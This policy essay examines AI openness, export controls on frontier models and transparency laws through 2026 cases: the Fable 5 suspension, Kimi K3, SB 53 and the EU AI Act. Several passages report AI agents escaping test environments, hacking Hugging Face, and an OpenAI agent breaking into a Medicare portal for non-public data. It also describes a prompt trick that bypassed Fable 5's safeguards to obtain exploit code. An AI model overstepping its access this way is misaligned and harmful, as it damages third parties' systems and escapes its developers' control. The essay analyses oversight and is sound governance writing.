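The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of protection. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the model, whereas the filtered models had never learned it.

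Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data doesn't help if users can supply it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous facts when someone put them in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models they tested were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what its developers had left out.

Hacking knowledge would probably be harder to filter out of a model than dangerous biological knowledge. A model can be a good general assistant without the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous, but the knowledge needed to repair programs includes much of what is needed to attack them. Filtering might therefore make open models safer in biology but do little about the hacking abilities that worried people in GLM-5.3.

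### Which kinds of openness are worth the risk?

Bostrom thought that almost any increase in openness in AI would be good in the near term, because useful technology would spread faster. He had doubts about the long term, when AI might become far more capable than people, and those doubts depended on what developers shared.

| What developers share | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
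|---|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Outsiders can find errors and improve the methods | May reveal too much about how to build the system | Clearly good, within that limit |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust one another | None that he singled out | Generally good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Could intensify the race | Mixed |
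| Science and source code | Benefits spread, and a small group is less likely to take everything | The leader may be unable to pause | Better early than late |

He favoured openness about safety partly because developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about performance. A system that can't do its job fails visibly, but a dangerous flaw may stay hidden until it is too late. Outside researchers may be less biased, and may care more about safety because they don't profit from finishing first.

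If developers publish their science and code early and stop before the final stage, they get many of the benefits of openness while avoiding the closest race. But if everyone expects them to stop, their openness is no longer a credible promise to share the most powerful AI, so rivals would have as much reason to race as before.

The verdict also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so even a small acceleration could matter greatly to people alive today if advanced AI cured diseases or extended life. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept a riskier race. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care more about avoiding extinction, and Bostrom thought a closer race looked bad from that point of view.

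Bostrom's 2016 list did not include the weights of trained models, which are now at the centre of the dispute. Releasing weights brings some of the same benefits as releasing code. But his advice to start open and close later works less well for weights, because attackers can keep using a model once its weights have been released.

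## How have companies and governments drawn the line on AI?

OpenAI's leaders planned early on to become less open over time, but at first the public heard only about the openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Within weeks, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and other leaders in response to Scott Alexander's essay about the careless developer. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building powerful AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone would benefit from AI once it was built, which did not require sharing the science. Musk agreed. The public did not see these emails until 2024, after Musk sued the company.

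### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek

OpenAI first held back a model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue almost any text in plausible English, and OpenAI feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, then larger versions in May and August. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had trained and released their own copy, using about $50,000 of rented computing.

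OpenAI alone decided to delay releasing the full model, but it gave its reasons, and sceptics could test the smaller versions or build their own. Some people accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. If OpenAI had released the model and guessed wrong about the danger, it couldn't have taken the model back, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay was needless.

OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as a service running on its own servers, which let it cut off abusers and charge for use. It kept GPT-4 on its servers too, and when it released the model in March 2023, it stopped disclosing size, training data and methods. It cited both competition and safety, but outsiders couldn't tell how much each had influenced the decision.

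Meta moved in the opposite direction for a while. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, but someone posted them online within about a week. That July it released Llama 2 under terms that let nearly every business use it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued a year later that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and said Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. By July 2025 he was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 the company withheld the weights of its new model, and people who had built businesses on Llama had no vote on either decision.

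In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a formal finding on open weights after receiving more than 300 public comments. It concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but didn't rule out future restrictions either. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence about marginal risk and to be ready to act. Anyone could submit evidence, read the reasoning and dispute it before any rule was made, and few later decisions gave outsiders as good a chance to take part.

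In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. After R1, American companies and officials could still keep American models closed, but that would not control what Americans could download.

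### The letter about Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it to find and fix software flaws.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The ban took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both versions for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the ban the first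 known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented evidence only orally. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

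Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the reported trick added almost no risk. Officials may have worried less about those flaws than about what else the trick might unlock. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, though it expected someone eventually would. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back on sale, and the Commerce Department published no tests that outsiders could compare with the company's.

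Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company had let American officials test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect it.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, called this letter's breadth unprecedented. The government does not publish such letters, so customers could read the order that had cut them off only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

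Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis novel and uncertain. The department cited a rule about military intelligence services in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners and named no military use. A more basic problem was that American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country only if the technology itself is "released", and people who use Fable 5 get answers without seeing the weights.

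Commerce could reply that a model's answers give away part of the technology. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on its answers. According to the essay, this probably isn't enough to count as releasing the technology. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules don't count giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code.

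If access to an online model counts as an export, officials can shut down almost any such model by private letter. The same rules exempt software already in wide circulation, so they would probably be harder to use against published weights. They would also achieve less. The government could order Anthropic to shut off access because the company had kept its weights. If Anthropic had published them, no letter to the company could have switched off the copies on other people's computers.

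### How access came back

People who had lost access contested the order in several ways. Within three days, a group of security executives asked the administration to lift it, arguing that the order could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Legion, a legal software start-up, sued on 23 June.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction.

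Access returned through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, probably because officials could approve its users by name. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the trick in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online the next day.

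Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to set aside staff and computing power for government testing, and to report serious bypasses quickly. Some of these promises may well make its models safer. But Anthropic made them to end a shutdown, and neither Congress nor the public helped set the terms.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but insisted that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual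 companies instead of rules that applied to everyone.

### Twenty companies first

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. An unnamed source attributed the request to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" abilities.

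OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. News reports described a stricter arrangement. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) said that officials would approve customers case by case, and that nobody outside knew the criteria. A security firm outside that group therefore had no published standard it could claim to meet.

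This time the public got some evidence, though it came from the company. OpenAI reported that the largest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of writing attacks. In the Chromium and Firefox browsers, OpenAI's model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. These results support both the officials' caution and OpenAI's view that a wider release would be safe. Who was right depended on how well the safeguards would hold, and OpenAI said it was using its own preview partly to test that.

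Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the White House cleared the model after further testing and talks, with the general launch set for 9 July. The delay lasted about two weeks. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it, writing that government approval of users should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

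An executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June was meant to make such reviews routine and voluntary. It directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its own case as voluntary too. But its main rival had just lost two products in an evening, which left OpenAI less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Kessler made the connection himself in July, when he told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path.

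### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted the weights later that month. It was probably the best open-weight model yet. American officials could not shut it down by sending a letter, so they looked for ways to discourage Americans from using it.

The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them, according to the technology news site The Decoder, citing Axios. After K3, supporters of restrictions regained influence. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host Chinese models legally liable for them. Another option, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The Decoder, was to bar American cloud companies from doing business with the developers.

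In Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), one person familiar with the discussions expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban: government purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models. Such pressure is harder to contest than a ban, because a company that drops a model after a warning has no order to challenge in court.

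White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling Fable. But he defended legitimate distillation as vital to open development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This separated the complaint about copying from the complaint about open release, which people often combine. If Moonshot took Anthropic's work, it would have done so whether or not it then released K3 openly.

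On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published the open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Signing did not oblige Google or OpenAI to release their best models, and both still earned their money from closed ones.

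### Test everything, ban nothing

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on the Monday. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that a ban would address neither of his two main fears.

Amodei's greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Whether that government published the weights would make no difference, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. His lesser fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the AI itself would have serious faults. He thought open-weight models could be riskier in these respects. But forbidding American businesses to use them would not stop criminals, because the ban would rarely apply to them.

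He proposed keeping advanced chips from China, punishing large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with much of the industry letter but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expected the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence could take years to reach everyone.

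The effect of a rule that treats all models alike depends on what counts as a pass. Suppose an open and a closed model can both help with a dangerous attack, and both refuse to. If testers look only at the refusals, both pass, although a criminal can retrain the open one for a small sum. If testers require safeguards that survive retraining, the closed model can still pass, but few open models could. Above a certain level of ability, this stricter test would work much like a ban on open models. Amodei wanted to use test results to judge how risky open models are, and pointed to new training methods that might make them safer. But someone has to choose the pass mark, and the companies that sell closed models would gain from a strict one.

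Enforcement is also difficult. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggested allowing a model into the American market only if it passed a test. That rule would bind a hospital or a cloud company in Texas but not a criminal who had downloaded the model elsewhere, so Amodei's objection to a ban also applies to this way of enforcing a test. He recognised that testing would have to be global and include China, and thought a limited agreement on biological weapons might be possible.

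The government did publish some test results for K3. A joint American and British assessment found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A guest on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast said that, according to the assessment, K3 was about six months behind American models in hacking. So officials had published more of their own evidence about a model they couldn't withdraw than about the one they had shut down. But in August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department that its testing centre, CAISI, had stopped publishing some of its results on Chinese models.

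### What Washington decided

The administration backed away from broad curbs after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. The AI framework that followed in early August relied on voluntary cooperation with developers and left out open models. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

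*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on its trade blacklist over distillation. In November the government instead restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The chip rules don't remove the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, but they may make its successors slower and more expensive to train. They are also closer to what Amodei had asked for than to what supporters of a ban wanted.

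The July dispute went better for the people affected than the June one, mainly because they heard about the plans before anything took effect. But the government was listening to some of the richest companies in the world, several of which sell the chips and servers that open models run on. A clinic that relied on a downloaded model was lucky that these companies shared its interests.

### China's draft list

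On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. The draft differs from the American letter in what it treats as an export.

| Question | American letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
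|---|---|---|
| May foreigners use the model over the internet? | Only with a licence | Yes, the draft leaves this out |
| May the company run the model on servers abroad? | Only with a licence | Controlled, for restricted models |
| What about technology that is already public? | Existing export rules exempt widely distributed software | Exempt |
| When could outsiders read the terms? | Four days after they took effect, through a newspaper | Before the list was final |

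The exemption protects releases such as K3, which nobody could recall anyway, but its protection for future releases is less certain. The draft simplifies licensing for open-source exports without removing it, so Beijing could gain a chance to refuse before a developer posts its next model. Even before the rules were final, exporters of the listed technologies had to register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. If China did start refusing licences, the supply of strong open models could shrink quickly, since Chinese companies make most of the popular ones.

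### Anthropic stops general releases

In June the government took Anthropic's newest models away from the public. On 30 November, in the post announcing the delay to Anthropic's next training run, Amodei said the company would also voluntarily stop releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

Holding back Mythos Preview repeats OpenAI's GPT-2 decision with a far more capable system, but without releasing the smaller versions that let outsiders check OpenAI's fears. The case for waiting is stronger than it was in 2019, because Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in real software, whereas OpenAI was mostly guessing. But the pause may provide less time than it would have in 2019, because the best open models are only months behind.

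During a pause on general release, chosen partners may still get a model, as they did with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's own staff can use it. The longer the pause lasts, the further the staff may get ahead of everyone else, which is the situation Kokotajlo warned about. Anthropic has at least told the public that it is holding models back, and why. But it will decide for itself when the filters are good enough. Customers who think they already are have nowhere to appeal, and neither do citizens who think the company shouldn't use such a model internally.

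## Can the public oversee AI without everyone holding it?

Anthropic's pause on general releases keeps powerful hacking tools away from criminals, but it also lets the company alone decide how to use them. Open governance without open release could deal with both problems. The developer would keep the weights private, while outsiders would have enough information about its models, and enough power, to challenge its decisions. Nuclear inspectors check uranium stocks without learning how to build a bomb, and geneticists apply to use health records they can't download freely. AI oversight is harder to arrange because most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

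### Four disclosures

In 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed, but they agreed on transparency. Their Time article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), set out a joint plan. AI companies said policy should be made democratically, but the public could hardly debate systems that even most experts knew nothing about. Ball and Kokotajlo thought this ignorance could lead to clueless laws, or to no law where one was needed.

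Under one proposal, a company would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The company would say what the AI can do without explaining how it achieved this. A government institute could publish the news without naming the company.

The timing matters because companies use models before releasing them. Anthropic proposed a different rule, under which developers would publish a summary of a model's tests when they deploy the model or add a substantial new capability. If "deploy" means release to customers, a company could use a model internally for a year before publishing anything about it.

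Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted developers to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI already published such documents. Users who know what a model is supposed to do can recognise a fault and report it. But the document contains only what the developer says it wants, so readers can't use it to rule out a hidden loyalty that someone trained into the model.

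The third disclosure was a safety case, a developer's argument that its system won't cause a catastrophe. Engineers write similar documents for nuclear plants and oil rigs. A developer might argue that its model can't copy itself to another computer, and support this with test results and a description of the network. Critics could attack each step. Companies could black out sensitive parts, and no regulator would have to approve the argument.

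Finally, the law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project went further, calling for companies to publish internal test scores, involve outside researchers and let employees speak out. Companies would have to publish the scores once their models reached agreed marks on certain tests. Kokotajlo also wanted chief executives to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret.

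### Using a model without taking it away

Kokotajlo's plan to admit at least ten thousand researchers is a form of structured access, in which chosen users can work with a technology under certain conditions but aren't given the technology itself. The researchers would send requests to a model on the company's servers. The company could record what they did and cut off anyone who misused the model.

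A company can give outsiders different levels of access to a model. Someone who can only ask it questions learns how it behaves in the situations they think to test. With more access, a researcher can train a temporary copy on new examples, or examine the calculations inside the model while it answers. The company can allow all this on its own machines without letting anyone download the weights. In the test by Marks and colleagues, only the teams that had the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective. A small group with deeper access might therefore find problems that a much larger group would miss if it could only chat with the model.

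| Instrument | What outsiders learn | What can stay hidden | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new capability | What some company's AI can now do | The method, and perhaps the company's name | Legislators and regulators |
| Published internal test scores | How far internal models are ahead of public ones | Abilities that nobody tested | Legislators, regulators and rivals |
| Published training goals | What the developer says it wants | Whether the training worked | Users who notice a departure |
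| Public safety case | Why the developer thinks the system is safe | Blacked-out evidence | Critics can object, but can't stop the work |
| Structured access | How the model responds to independent tests | The weights, and usually the training data | Researchers, if they may publish |
| Free speech for employees | Doubts and disputes inside the company | Anything the staff haven't noticed | Journalists, courts and regulators |

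Researchers remain dependent on an AI company if it can choose and dismiss them. In the European Union, national regulators vet researchers who want to study the risks that large social media platforms create, and the platforms must then give approved researchers the data. A similar rule for AI would let researchers keep working after publishing findings that embarrass the company.

### What the law requires

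California replaced the vetoed bill with a narrower one, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They also send the state's emergency office regular summaries, which the public doesn't see, of the risks from using their models internally.

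Companies write these frameworks themselves, so the state can punish them for breaking their commitments but not for making weak ones. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this accusation because the commitment was public. But only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group had to hope that an official would take up its complaint.

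New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but sets up a state office to oversee companies and gives them less time to report incidents.

The EU has stronger powers. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give officials technical documents on request. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers, as The Next Web reported that month.

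| Law | Who must hear about a serious incident, and when | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state emergency office, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The state, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and removal from the market |

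A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to all of SB 53's duties. The EU's maximum fine is at least fifteen times as large. But the EU's law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers experiments that go wrong inside a company. The Commission may soon test that view. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

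The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, including an accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

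How officials apply these laws will matter as much as what the laws require. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, according to Constantin (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

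### What companies disclose without being forced

The most recent Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, shows how much companies disclosed before these laws took effect. Wan and colleagues drew up 100 indicators, each a piece of information a company could publish, such as the energy used in training or how it enforces its rules for users. They contacted 23 companies, and scored 13 companies on every indicator. Seven sent in their own reports. The team compiled the rest from public documents, using AI agents to search and checking the results by hand. After scoring, it gave companies a chance to respond.

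IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM mainly serves other businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model.

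The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs published figures for the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

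Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. They disclosed more about tests of capability and risk, but often left out what an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score may reflect either a model's capability or training on the answers.

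The index counts what companies publish, but it can't show whether the information is true or whether anyone can act on it. It also leaves out what companies tell governments privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. SB 53's summaries on internal use are an example. Officials who read these summaries can act on them, but voters can't tell whether they do.

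### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

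| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 days |
| Staff notice the email | 11 September | about 36 hours |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | about 19 September | about 8 days |

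OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The company explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Few of the measures Ball and Kokotajlo proposed would have revealed the breach sooner. Published test scores might have warned Australia that OpenAI's agents could hack, but not that one had done so. Outside researchers would have tested a model without seeing the logs of OpenAI's own training runs. Employees could have spoken up after the security team recorded the breach, but nobody seems to have known about it before then. A safety case would have been more useful. If OpenAI had published an argument that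 its internal agents couldn't reach other people's systems, critics might have found the flaw in advance, and the breach would have proved the argument wrong.

If the breach had counted as a reportable incident, a legal deadline would have shortened the 29 days. California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August and New York's 72 hours on 15 August. But California's law, SB 53, counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face hack either, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. Any report would also have gone to California or New York, not to Australia.

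A reporting deadline would not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. It did so only after the Hugging Face hack led it to search back through billions of runs. A rule requiring developers to monitor their agents as they work, and to stop any that attack other systems, would have helped Australia more than faster notification.

The Australian public did learn a lot afterwards. A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, in October, though Sam Altman did not appear, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. In November, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which exposed delays by both the government and OpenAI. Officials at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called the timing and method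 of OpenAI's first notice inadequate in their *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. They advised the government to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

The government now plans to require such reports and create an AI regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It intends to introduce a law in 2027. This is open governance working slowly. Because OpenAI eventually told people what had happened, they could question those responsible and may get new rules. Australia can fine a company that sells there, but it can't easily search a data centre in Texas for breaches that nobody has reported.

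### Who chooses what the public sees?

A company that reports voluntarily can choose which incidents to mention. OpenAI has published many of its own, including six at once in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of a company that has reported none. The other company may have better agents, or it may not have looked for incidents. If the public punishes whichever company reports the most, companies will learn to look less.

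Outside evaluators can correct some of this bias, but they usually see a company's systems on terms the company sets. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance "every scrap of information" they want to publish. Its author had just spent months negotiating what the public could learn about the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator's report can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead because of what the company kept out.

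Auditors have a further reason to be lenient if the company pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported many factories as just within the legal limit when they were over it. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

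The White House accord resembles the old system in Gujarat because the six companies hire their own auditors. Judging an AI system is also harder than measuring smoke, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch. The experiment suggests that a cheap improvement would be to have the companies pay into a fund and a public body assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work.

Rivals also learn from openness about capabilities. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, two closely matched teams took more risks when each knew how capable the other was. Leaving the company's name out of disclosures would help little when only a few companies could have built the system. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would find things out sooner, but thinks that company leaders and governments will exaggerate this downside. He argues that a safety case mostly contains arguments that wouldn't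 help anyone build AI faster.

The idea that the public can oversee AI without everyone holding it is more convincing for safety cases than for structured access. If ten thousand people can use a model, some will probably pass on what they learn, and a rival could use their accounts to collect answers for distillation. Limits on the number of requests would slow this. Developers could also give different audiences different amounts of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al.) considers reports to government, industry and civil society. A regulator might get the full account within days and the public a shorter one a few months later. A fixed date for the public version would stop officials and companies from agreeing to keep the information secret indefinitely.

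### Owning a share

People might also gain influence over AI by owning part of the companies that build it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposed that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, with shares that people anywhere could buy. The rules would encourage foreign ownership and make it harder for the government to confiscate the shares. He considered this far from ideal, but possibly the best practical choice if AGI comes soon, because it relies on existing companies and laws.

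Shared ownership could make an AI race less dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind a rival's victory less. A country whose pension funds own a tenth of an American AI company would still lose some power if that company won, but it would also get a tenth of the profit. That would give it less reason to cut corners on safety or sabotage the company.

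But most people have little money to invest. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth. If people bought AI shares in proportion to what they own, that half would get about 2% of the profits and, at one vote per share, about 2% of the votes. A government could correct this by giving shares away, though that would make Bostrom's proposal somewhat less simple.

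Shareholders may not get even that much influence. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls more than half the votes, because his shares carry extra voting power. Other investors could profit from Meta's decision to stop releasing its best model, but they couldn't have reversed it. Open ownership mainly spreads the proceeds of AI. To have a say in how companies build it, the public would still need laws and regulators.

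### Checking a rival's data centre

National laws can't reassure one country about another's AI. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its own weights or methods. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario about such a deal, treats transparency as several separate choices: who sees the secrets behind the training methods, who can monitor the data centres closely enough to know what is running there, and how soon anyone hears about new experiments.

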